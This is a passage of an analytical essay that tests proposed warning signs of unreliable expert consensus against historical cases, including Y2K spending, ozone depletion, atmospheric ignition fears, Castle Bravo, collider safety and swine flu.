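If the repairs prevented only small failures, those failures would have had to cost an average of $365 per resident to justify the full $100 billion. That seems unlikely, given how easily small firms coped. Spending that much therefore made sense only if there was a substantial chance of something much worse, such as a long failure of the banking system.

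In 1998 it was reasonable to think that the repairs were worth making. Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption at 5% even with repairs under way, and the chance without any repairs must have been higher. If the repairs reduced it from 15% to 5%, for example, they would have been worth $100 billion as long as the disruption would have cost $1 trillion or more.

Organisations could also have spent only part of the $100 billion. Suppose spending $40 billion on banks, power, telephones and other critical systems would have removed most of the danger. If the worst remaining loss was $200 billion, the other $60 billion would have been worth spending only if it reduced the chance of that loss by at least 30 percentage points. Quiggin's criticism is most convincing when applied to this additional spending.

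The sum also leaves out some side benefits. Many companies replaced old equipment that they would soon have replaced anyway, and some made their first complete list of their computer systems. If a fifth of the money bought things of lasting value, the net cost was $80 billion, and every figure in the middle column falls by a fifth.

### Why nobody wanted to be the one who did nothing

Quiggin thinks the main cause of the overspending was one-sided blame, where people expect to be punished for one kind of mistake but not for the opposite one. Managers could lose their jobs if they skipped the repairs and suffered a failure, but if they made needless repairs, they could say the repairs had worked.

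Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and prevents a 5% chance of a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $25,000, so the firm should wait. But a manager who does not pay for the repair and would be blamed for a failure will probably order it anyway. If thousands of managers do the same, a country can spend far too much on repairs without anyone acting dishonestly.

Lawyers and auditors added to the pressure. Jurors in the United States tended to have little sympathy for companies that had ignored a known risk, and this risk was famous and easy to explain. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they might not approve their accounts unless the clients got their critical systems certified. Suppliers then wrote letters that avoided promising anything. In July 1999 Congress passed a law to discourage frivolous lawsuits over the problem, but most of the money had already been spent.

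Officials and regulated companies had little reason to save money. Brown and Campbell pointed out that such organisations would try to fix every fault, because they could pass on their costs and their failures would harm many other people.

Consultants and manufacturers profited directly. Thomas, formerly one of those consultants, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that they could sell replacements. He also admits that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell services and partly because they thought it necessary to get attention. Quiggin thinks the consultants took advantage of an existing alarm rather than creating it.

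Guenier wrote that he knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more, and he took this as a sign that the risk was real. This evidence is less convincing because managers who feared blame only for failure would have kept going even if their tests had found nothing.

Lawsuits cannot explain all of the spending. Quiggin argues that the alarm was largely confined to English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. But some analysts cited by the Senate committee believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

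In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was installing accounting software that stored years as two digits. His manager warned that the software would begin to fail in 1999. Senior staff replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The manager resigned a few months later, and the bank eventually had to spend a fortune on repairs.

### An expert who checked and calmed down

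Anderson changed his mind about the danger by looking at actual systems. In 1996 the possibility of unrest had helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. Two years later he joined a committee that asked every part of Cambridge University to list and check its systems. The university was a good test case because its departments treated hospital patients, ran particle accelerators and organised flights, while its colleges operated much like hotels.

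Most of the systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones were personal computers that only needed their date reset by hand. The university had to replace a few items, including some laboratory counters and three burglar alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for instance, staff could fit an ordinary one in half an hour.

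His survey gives some support to both sides. It shows that a large and varied organisation could have coped with the faults it had to deal with itself. But some expensive equipment, including scanners, would have failed without the manufacturers' corrections, and he excluded those systems when judging how serious the remaining faults were.

Anderson published his findings on 11 December 1999, too late to affect the spending. His warnings in 1997 and 1998 had received enormous press coverage, but he found that journalists thought his reassurance was boring.

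### What people could see in 1998

The clearest warning sign was that many of the people who warned of the danger also sold services to address it. Gartner, whose forecasts were among the most widely quoted, advised companies on how to prepare. But this sign did not apply to every alarmed expert, since neither Anderson nor Bennett was selling repairs.

Quiggin notes that people took a sound argument about old mainframe computers and extended it to personal computers, then to electronic devices of every kind. By June 1998 a briefing from the House of Commons Library listed vending machines, lifts and vehicles among the things that could be affected. The term "compliance" was also vague. A device could fail a compliance test because it would print the wrong date or because it would stop working, and only the second problem mattered much.

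The experts who dominated the discussion knew more about computer code than about how organisations cope without it. There was already evidence of how they cope from the early 1990s, when an IRA bomb in the Bishopsgate district of London destroyed the computers of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but no firm was reported to have closed as a result, even though computer companies had long claimed that the average firm could not survive a serious loss of its systems.

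Countries' reactions also differed too much for all of them to be right. By about 1997, Anderson had noticed that large British companies were each spending more than £100 million on the problem, while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic, which had much the same equipment, were doing nothing about it.

Sceptics did not generally lose their jobs, but few people listened to them. Quiggin suggests that survivalists who predicted the end of civilisation made the official programmes look moderate. Officials could then dismiss people who wanted to do less as extremists of the opposite kind.

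Engineers could easily have tested the forecast that 2% of embedded chips would fail, even though they could not set the clocks forward across a whole country's power and banking systems. If the forecast had been true, the chance of finding no failures among 300 randomly chosen chips would have been about 0.2% (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002). Many organisations ran their own tests but would not share the results. In late 1997 Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a clearing house for information about hospital equipment, saying it could not verify the information.

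## Cases where the experts were right

In every case so far, experts were wrong or have been accused of being wrong, so the warning signs still need checking against cases where experts were right. Experts correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. They were also right to dismiss the fear that an atomic bomb would set fire to the air, and almost certainly right to dismiss the fear that particle colliders would destroy the Earth.

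### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made good refrigerants and spray-can gases because they hardly react with anything. Thomas Midgley, who had put lead in petrol, also led the team that developed them. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, explained in *Nature* where the gases end up. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, so over decades they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

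Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom may destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. This matters because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer, correctly replied that nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and argued that governments should wait for evidence. It promised to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. Others in the industry pointed out that volcanoes also release chlorine. This argument was weaker because most volcanic chlorine dissolves in water and rains out before reaching the stratosphere.

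The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at a steady rate. Its estimate was about 7% in 1976, with a range of 2% to 20%. It rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and to its most reassuring level, 2–4%, in 1984. The estimate changed mostly because chemists remeasured the speeds of important reactions.

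In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. The models included reactions between gases but left out the icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. On the surfaces of these clouds, harmless chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight splits in spring, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Some scientists suspected changes in the winds rather than chlorine, until research aircraft flew into the hole in 1987 and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest.

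The experts were therefore right about the danger but underestimated its size. The academy's figures were global averages for the distant future, so they can't be compared directly with a seasonal loss over one continent. But a NASA team calculated in 2009 that without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. That is far more than the academy ever estimated, partly because the team assumed that production would have kept growing.

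Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 official assessment, which the WMO helped to run, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

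Recovery may come later than those dates. The treaty exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its negotiators expected little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found leaks of about 3.6% instead of the expected 0.5%, enough to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds, and adds that ozone within the hole stayed above the levels of the worst years.

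When a disaster is prevented, it is hard to show that the warning was right. This is much less of a problem for the treaty than for the year 2000 bug, because scientists measured the damage before governments acted.

### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction would spread.

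A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation, which hot electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the air hot. The physicists therefore had to compare the rates at which fusion produces energy and radiation carries it away, at every temperature a bomb might create.

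Three Manhattan Project scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946. They found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. When they did not know a number, they chose a value that made the danger look greater. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch.

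Even so, at slightly above 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material completely. The first atomic bomb, tested at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, fissioned little more than a kilogram.

The people who judged this risk were few, worked in secret and badly wanted the bomb. They also disagreed about how to describe their answer. The novelist Pearl Buck recalled in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, insisted in 1976 that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*,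 an essay from the research group AI Impacts, describes both accounts and notes that a three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

The scientists' written conclusion was more careful than Bethe's. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The project's official history left out this caveat and stated that "science and common sense" had ruled the danger out.

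The calculation was secret, so few outsiders could object to it. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, did object, writing to Bethe in March 1946 about plans to explode a bomb under water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but thought the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. His letter reached General Groves, the head of the project, but had no clear effect.

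The small group was right. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no explosion could ignite the air or the oceans. The oceans would burn only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and were lit by a 20-million-megaton bomb.

### The reaction that Los Alamos left out

Physicists at the same laboratory seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb eight years after the ignition report. They expected Castle Bravo, which the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15.

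The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed lithium-7 would do nothing. But the bomb's very fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and contributed most of the extra power. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Bravo as an example of a sound theory applied through a faulty model. The designers understood nuclear physics and knew the stakes were high, but they left out an important reaction.

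A similar mistake in the ignition calculation would not necessarily have been fatal, because that calculation, unlike the Bravo forecast, left room for a large error. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the middle of the predicted range. If the 1946 report had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor, the safety margin at the temperature where it was narrowest would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.6, low enough for the air to burn. But the margin was much wider at temperatures a real bomb could reach.

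### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, press reports suggested that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to examine this fear and two others. One was that a collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. The other was that a collision might create a "strangelet", a clump of an unfamiliar kind of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into the same matter.

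The physicists' main reply was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply, without destroying it.

This argument was incomplete because debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through, while two beams that meet head-on can leave debris moving slowly enough to do harm. In a report published by CERN, the European physics laboratory, a group of researchers therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside new stars and destroy them. The group used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion for each year RHIC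 ran.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler gap in the safety argument. Nobody can live on a destroyed planet, so people would find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using planet formation times, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This result was still reassuring, but RHIC had by then relied on a flawed safety argument for five years of operation.

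Physicists made a stronger safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that several theories predict that any tiny black hole would evaporate immediately. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth, and any harm they caused would be evident. If both arguments failed, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

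The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the standard of safety, not the physics. Over ten years, a risk of 2 in a billion per year comes to about 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people, and no laboratory would be allowed to run an experiment that was certain to kill 120. According to AI Impacts, he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help decide the acceptable level of risk well in advance.

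### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the published figure.

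| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall risk when the report says 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. A report that puts a danger at 10% is about as useful with it as without it.

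Serious flaws are common enough to matter. One statistical model of medical journals implied that editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. The CERN strangelet argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

A legal study, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC assessment is in error. It reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that. But the study's own numbers are an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The 1 in 10 figure comes from a survey of statistical results in two journals, where most of the errors were in rounding or copying.

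The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to measure. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument, which seems too pessimistic. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, and a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if several separate speculations about physics were all true. Still, their demand for an explicit argument is reasonable when the stakes are this high.

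The best protection against a flawed argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two arguments can both fail for the same reason, for example if they both rely on a mistaken theory of gravity.

The formula also shows how strict Compton's limit was. If a flawed ignition calculation had meant even a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, he would have needed to be at least 99.97% sure the calculation was sound. After Castle Bravo, it is hard to be that confident in any single calculation.

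### Which signs were present

The table includes Castle Bravo as a contrast because the prediction for that test came from the same laboratory as the ignition report and was wrong. The ozone entries describe the scientists who warned of the danger and cover the period up to 1985. Manufacturers had an obvious interest in the answer, but they were the dissenters and had no trouble being heard.

| Warning sign | Ozone | Ignition | Colliders | Castle Bravo |
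|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested assessor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalised dissent | No | None known, but secrecy kept most critics out | No | None known |
| Narrow panel | Partly: little expertise in polar clouds | Yes | Yes: almost all physicists | Yes |
| Single line of evidence | Mostly: models of gas reactions | Yes: theory | No | Yes: one model |
| Dropped caveats | No: the academy published wide ranges | Yes: the official history | Partly: spoken claims went beyond the papers | Unclear |
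| No test against outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the test gave an immediate answer |
| Vague quantity | No | No | No | No |

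## Which warning signs told errors from sound judgements

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common among errors than among sound judgements. The physicists who concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were a small, secretive group with a strong interest in the answer, and they were right. Philosophers and historians have proposed general tests for when to trust expert consensus, and a few researchers have tallied the outcomes of past warnings.

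### Miller's three conditions

Miller argues that outsiders should rely on a consensus when shared knowledge best explains it. Experts may also agree by luck, through bias, or because agreement suits them. He proposes three conditions that make those explanations less likely: shared standards, several lines of evidence that agree, and social diversity.

Experts share standards when they use terms and judge evidence in the same way. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, delegates agreed on population policy partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for any factual claim.

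A sound judgement rests on agreeing evidence from different methods, such as animal experiments and studies of human populations, and the experts must not have ignored or suppressed evidence that seems to point the other way. The source of the evidence also matters, because followers who agree with a guru add nothing to the guru's credibility. Similarly, the geneticists who took the recessive theory of feeblemindedness from Goddard added little to its credibility by agreeing with him.

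To show why social diversity matters too, Miller imagines that every kind of study finds passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies paid for all of them. Although the evidence is varied, the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

Several unrelated biases can also push a field in the same direction. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An eminent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also earned more from antacids, which patients kept taking, than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

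An outsider can check Miller's conditions before anyone knows whether the experts are right. The conditions would have counted against the agreement on leaded petrol, because industry paid for nearly all the research, and against the agreement on atmospheric ignition, because it came from a few physicists using one theory. Miller accepts that a claim can be well supported even if the consensus behind it fails his conditions. In that case the agreement adds no support, and people have to judge the argument itself. The good reason to trust the ignition report was the safety margin in its calculation.

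### Oreskes and the risk of circularity

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who also values diversity, examines episodes that people cite to discredit science, including eugenics, in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She argues that informed scientists visibly disagreed at the time, so there had been no true consensus.

This argument can become circular. If any dissent shows that there was no consensus, a defender of science can explain away every failure, because somebody nearly always disagrees. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker holds that consensus requires complete agreement, and he uses this rule to dismiss historical counterexamples. Under his rule, a large field would almost never have a consensus. Miller calculates in reply that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

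Oreskes's claim is not circular if people decide beforehand what counts as informed dissent and apply the same rule to cases where the experts were right. For example, they could require a critic to have relevant training and make a specific public objection that others can check. Heron's criticism of the eugenic pedigrees meets this standard, as does Davis's argument about gut bacteria. Bridgman's letter about igniting the oceans does not, because it was private and he admitted he knew little nuclear physics.

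A fixed rule for what counts as informed dissent lets us test whether it marks expert errors, and it does not always do so. No known critic warned the designers of Castle Bravo about lithium-7, and before 1974 nobody was warning that CFCs would destroy ozone. Informed dissent also occurs when the majority is right. Peter Duesberg, the leading scientist to deny that HIV causes AIDS, was a biologist who set out his reasons in a book. Visible dissent is a good reason to look more closely at a consensus, but a consensus can also be wrong when there is no visible dissent.

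Miller's conditions leave a smaller loophole of the same kind, because they are matters of degree. He suggests that past agreements among scientists who were nearly all men may have deserved less trust than they got. Unless someone says beforehand how much diversity is enough, a defender of the conditions can always claim after a failure that there was too little.

### Mazur's 31 health warnings

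In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur (2004) examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. Using research from the decades that followed, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false.

Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if the news was not already full of other health threats. Hyped warnings were "no more or less likely to be valid" than others, according to a finding quoted in Resources' review of the book *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

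The table illustrates how much the source of a warning might matter. The totals are Mazur's, but the split between sources is invented to fit them. In that split, 80% of warnings from research are true, compared with 37.5% of other warnings.

| Source of the warning | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Officials or campaigners | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| All | 18 | 13 | 31 |

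In this example, 67% of the true warnings (12 of 18) and 23% of the false ones (3 of 13) came from ordinary research. A true warning was therefore about 2.9 times as likely as a false one to come from that source (the likelihood ratio). Someone who gave a new warning a 10% chance of being true should raise that to 24% if it came from ordinary research, and lower it to about 5% if it came from an official or a campaigner.

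These figures are very uncertain because there are only 31 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.0 to 8.2, so the source of a warning could be almost useless or very informative as a sign of whether it was true. If later evidence showed that two of the 12 true research warnings were false, the ratio would fall to 1.9. The overall share of true warnings, 58%, also has a wide interval, from 41% to 74%.

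Mazur's sample also contains only warnings that became public controversies. A reviewer of Mazur's book pointed out in the magazine *Choice* that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and later proved true. Such a study might include William Mansfield Clark's private warning in 1922 about lead dust in busy streets.

The signs can also mislead in individual cases. Rachel Carson warned about the insecticide DDT in 1962 as a writer, not as a researcher at an institution. Her readers remembered a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Both of Mazur's signs therefore counted against her, but DDT did harm a wide range of wildlife.

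### How the definition changes the count

Other collections give very different results. Hooker (2010), in *Health Scares*, reviewed 158 publications on 49 topics and found that most of the scares were false alarms. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong compared global warming with 26 earlier alarms and judged all 26 either false or so exaggerated that the remedies did more harm than the problem, according to PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), an opinion article. If 58% of such alarms were true, as in Mazur's sample, the chance that all 26 would be false is less than one in a billion, so Green and Armstrong must have chosen or judged their cases differently from Mazur.

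The word "scare" suggests exaggeration. A later review, also called *Health Scares*, distinguishes scares by the gap between perceived and actual risk. It lists hormone replacement therapy as an example, but Hansen and Tickner classify the link between that treatment and breast cancer as a real risk.

Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of the 88 alleged false alarms they examined as real, partly because they required "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was absent. That standard is hard to meet. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

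Their list shows how much the definition matters. They classified 28 cases as real risks, 32 as unsettled and 11 as alarms that regulators never acted on. In another 7 cases, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and in 6 the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

| What counts as a false alarm | Cases out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Regulators acted, and there is high confidence that the risk was absent | 4 |
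| Also alarms on which regulators never acted | At most 15 |
| Also half of the unsettled cases | At most 31 |
| Also all of the unsettled cases | At most 47 |

The larger numbers are upper limits because some of the added cases were real dangers. The 11 alarms without regulation include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. They also include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was false but never accepted by most experts. Using a looser definition therefore adds more groundless fears to the count, but not necessarily more errors by experts.

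Cox objects that labelling the 28 cases as real meant treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proof of cause. If half of those cases were unsettled, the upper limit on false alarms would rise from 47 to 61, but the number of demonstrated false alarms would still be four. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that false alarms are rare, but doesn't show that they are common.

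In *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, some epidemiologists make a related complaint that critics who blame false findings for costly policies gave no clear examples and ignored the harm from dangers that studies miss.

Hansen and Tickner found few similarities in how the four false alarms they studied arose. They also thought it was virtually impossible to know in advance that the saccharin and swine flu risks were not real. If they are right, no list of warning signs would have helped people spot those errors.

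### The swine flu decision

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a respiratory infection, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended that the government buy 200 million doses of vaccine.

Some experts later said that Sencer and a few members of the advisory committee had considered the proposal to store the vaccine, but only during a break, and had decided that distribution would take too long. This was a serious concern, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before a pandemic caused massive outbreaks. But the rest of the committee did not hear the argument, so they could not challenge it. According to one account cited by Hansen and Tickner, officials also carefully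 staged the hearings in Congress and excluded dissent.

The evidence was also less varied than it seemed. Both theories about the timing of epidemics relied on the same short record of past outbreaks. An American study of monkeys later found that the virus was mild, as the British experiment on volunteers had.

Federal, state and local agencies spent about $124 million on the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost the federal government another $100 million. With these costs included, the programme would have needed about a 6% chance of preventing an epidemic to be worthwhile, instead of the 3.5% implied by the original budget. That threshold is still low enough to make the decision defensible.

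### The cases against the seven signs

The table covers the prevailing judgement in each case. "Partly" means a sign was weak, disputed or true of only some of the people involved. "No" includes cases with no known example.

| Case | Outcome | Interested assessor | Penalised dissent | Narrow panel | Single line of evidence | Dropped caveats | No test against outcomes | Vague quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
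| Eugenics | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Missed danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear growth | Far too high | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Meltdown rate | Probably too low | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA | False alarm | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Year 2000 problem | Partly exaggerated | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
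| Swine flu | False alarm | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Castle Bravo | Too low | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Ozone | Right | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Ignition | Right | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colliders | Almost certainly right | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |

These are the main reasons for the scores:

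- Eugenics: campaigners often judged the evidence, most of which came from family studies. Doctors could have tested part of the theory.
- Leaded petrol: the scores cover 1925 to 1970. Industry paid for most of the research, and some critics lost contracts or were left off official panels.
- Nuclear growth: promoters of the industry extrapolated past demand, though agencies in several countries did so.
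- Meltdown rate: the sponsor wanted reassurance, the estimate came from one method, and reviewers found weak statistics.
- Recombinant DNA: the scientists wanted to continue their work, few knew much about epidemics, and nobody put a number on the risk.
- Year 2000 problem: many people who gave warnings also sold repairs. Sceptics kept their jobs but got little hearing.
- Swine flu: officials gave alternatives little discussion, but the next winter provided a quick test.
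- Castle Bravo: the designers relied on one model, which the explosion tested immediately.
- Ozone: the chemists had nothing to sell, but their models left out polar clouds.
- Ignition: the bomb's makers judged the danger in secret, which kept most critics from being heard.
- Colliders: physicists judged their own machines but used several independent arguments.

### Which signs separate errors from successes

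Adding up the warning signs does not separate the errors from the sound judgements. If "partly" counts as half, atmospheric ignition scores 5.5 out of 7, the same as eugenics and recombinant DNA. Ozone and swine flu both score 2. The errors average 4.4 and the sound judgements 3.7.

The panel was at least somewhat narrow in all eleven cases, so this warning sign does not distinguish errors from sound judgements. Panels are often narrow because few people understand a new technology, and most of these people work on it. Asking which discipline is missing can still help. For example, infectious disease was largely unrepresented at Asilomar.

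Judgements clearly lacked a test against outcomes in all three successes but in only three of the eight errors. This does not mean that experts do better without feedback, because in two of the successes physicists were using well-tested theories to rule out events that had never happened. Feedback seems to matter more for how long an error lasts. The designers of Castle Bravo learned of their mistake at once, while Kehoe's view of lead survived for decades.

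A vague quantity appears in three errors and no successes, which makes it the clearest warning sign in the table. It is also a plausible one, because nobody can measure an undefined quantity or refute a claim about it. But the pattern could easily be a coincidence. If the three cases with the sign were spread at random among the eleven, there would be a 34% chance that none of them fell among the three successes.

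Reliance on a single line of evidence is clearly present in six of the eight errors and one of the three successes, making it about 2.3 times as common among the errors. The comparison between Castle Bravo and the colliders supports using it as a warning sign. In both cases, physicists with an interest in the project judged the risk, but only the collider physicists had several independent arguments. Dropped caveats separate the groups less well, since they are only 1.5 times as common among the errors. They are also better evidence about the public version of a claim than about the original research.

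These ratios are rough because the sample has only three successes, all of them famous. The scorer also knows the outcomes, so hindsight bias may affect the scores. A better test would use a large random sample of expert judgements, including dull ones that proved right, and hide the outcomes from the scorers.

### Interested assessors

The experts had a stake in the answer in seven of the eight errors and two of the three successes, so a stake was only 1.3 times as common among the errors. Someone who gives an expert assurance a 10% chance of being wrong should raise that to about 13% on learning that the experts have a stake in it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone without a stake has checked the answer. For about forty years, hardly anyone independent checked the assurances about leaded petrol.

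Interest is the only one of the seven signs that suggests which way an error will go. In six of the errors, the assessors had a clear interest in one conclusion, and in five of those they erred towards it: eugenics, leaded petrol, nuclear growth, the meltdown rate and the year 2000 problem. Recombinant DNA is the exception, since the scientists wanted to continue their experiments but overestimated the danger. Chance alone would produce at least five matches out of six about 11% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The other signs occur with errors in both directions. For example, one narrow panel overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, and another underestimated the danger of lead.

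People's interests can bias their estimates even when nobody lies. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whom Hansen and Tickner cite, argues that people with a stake in a technology tend to underestimate its risks, partly because they treat unidentified hazards as zero risk. Looking less for hazards therefore makes the technology appear safer.

Interests other than money also matter. Public agencies may hesitate to acknowledge a hazard because people will then expect them to act, and may ask why they did not act sooner. Managers facing the Y2K bug had the opposite incentive, to order repairs they might not need. It helps to ask which mistake would harm the assessor more.

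### Penalised dissent

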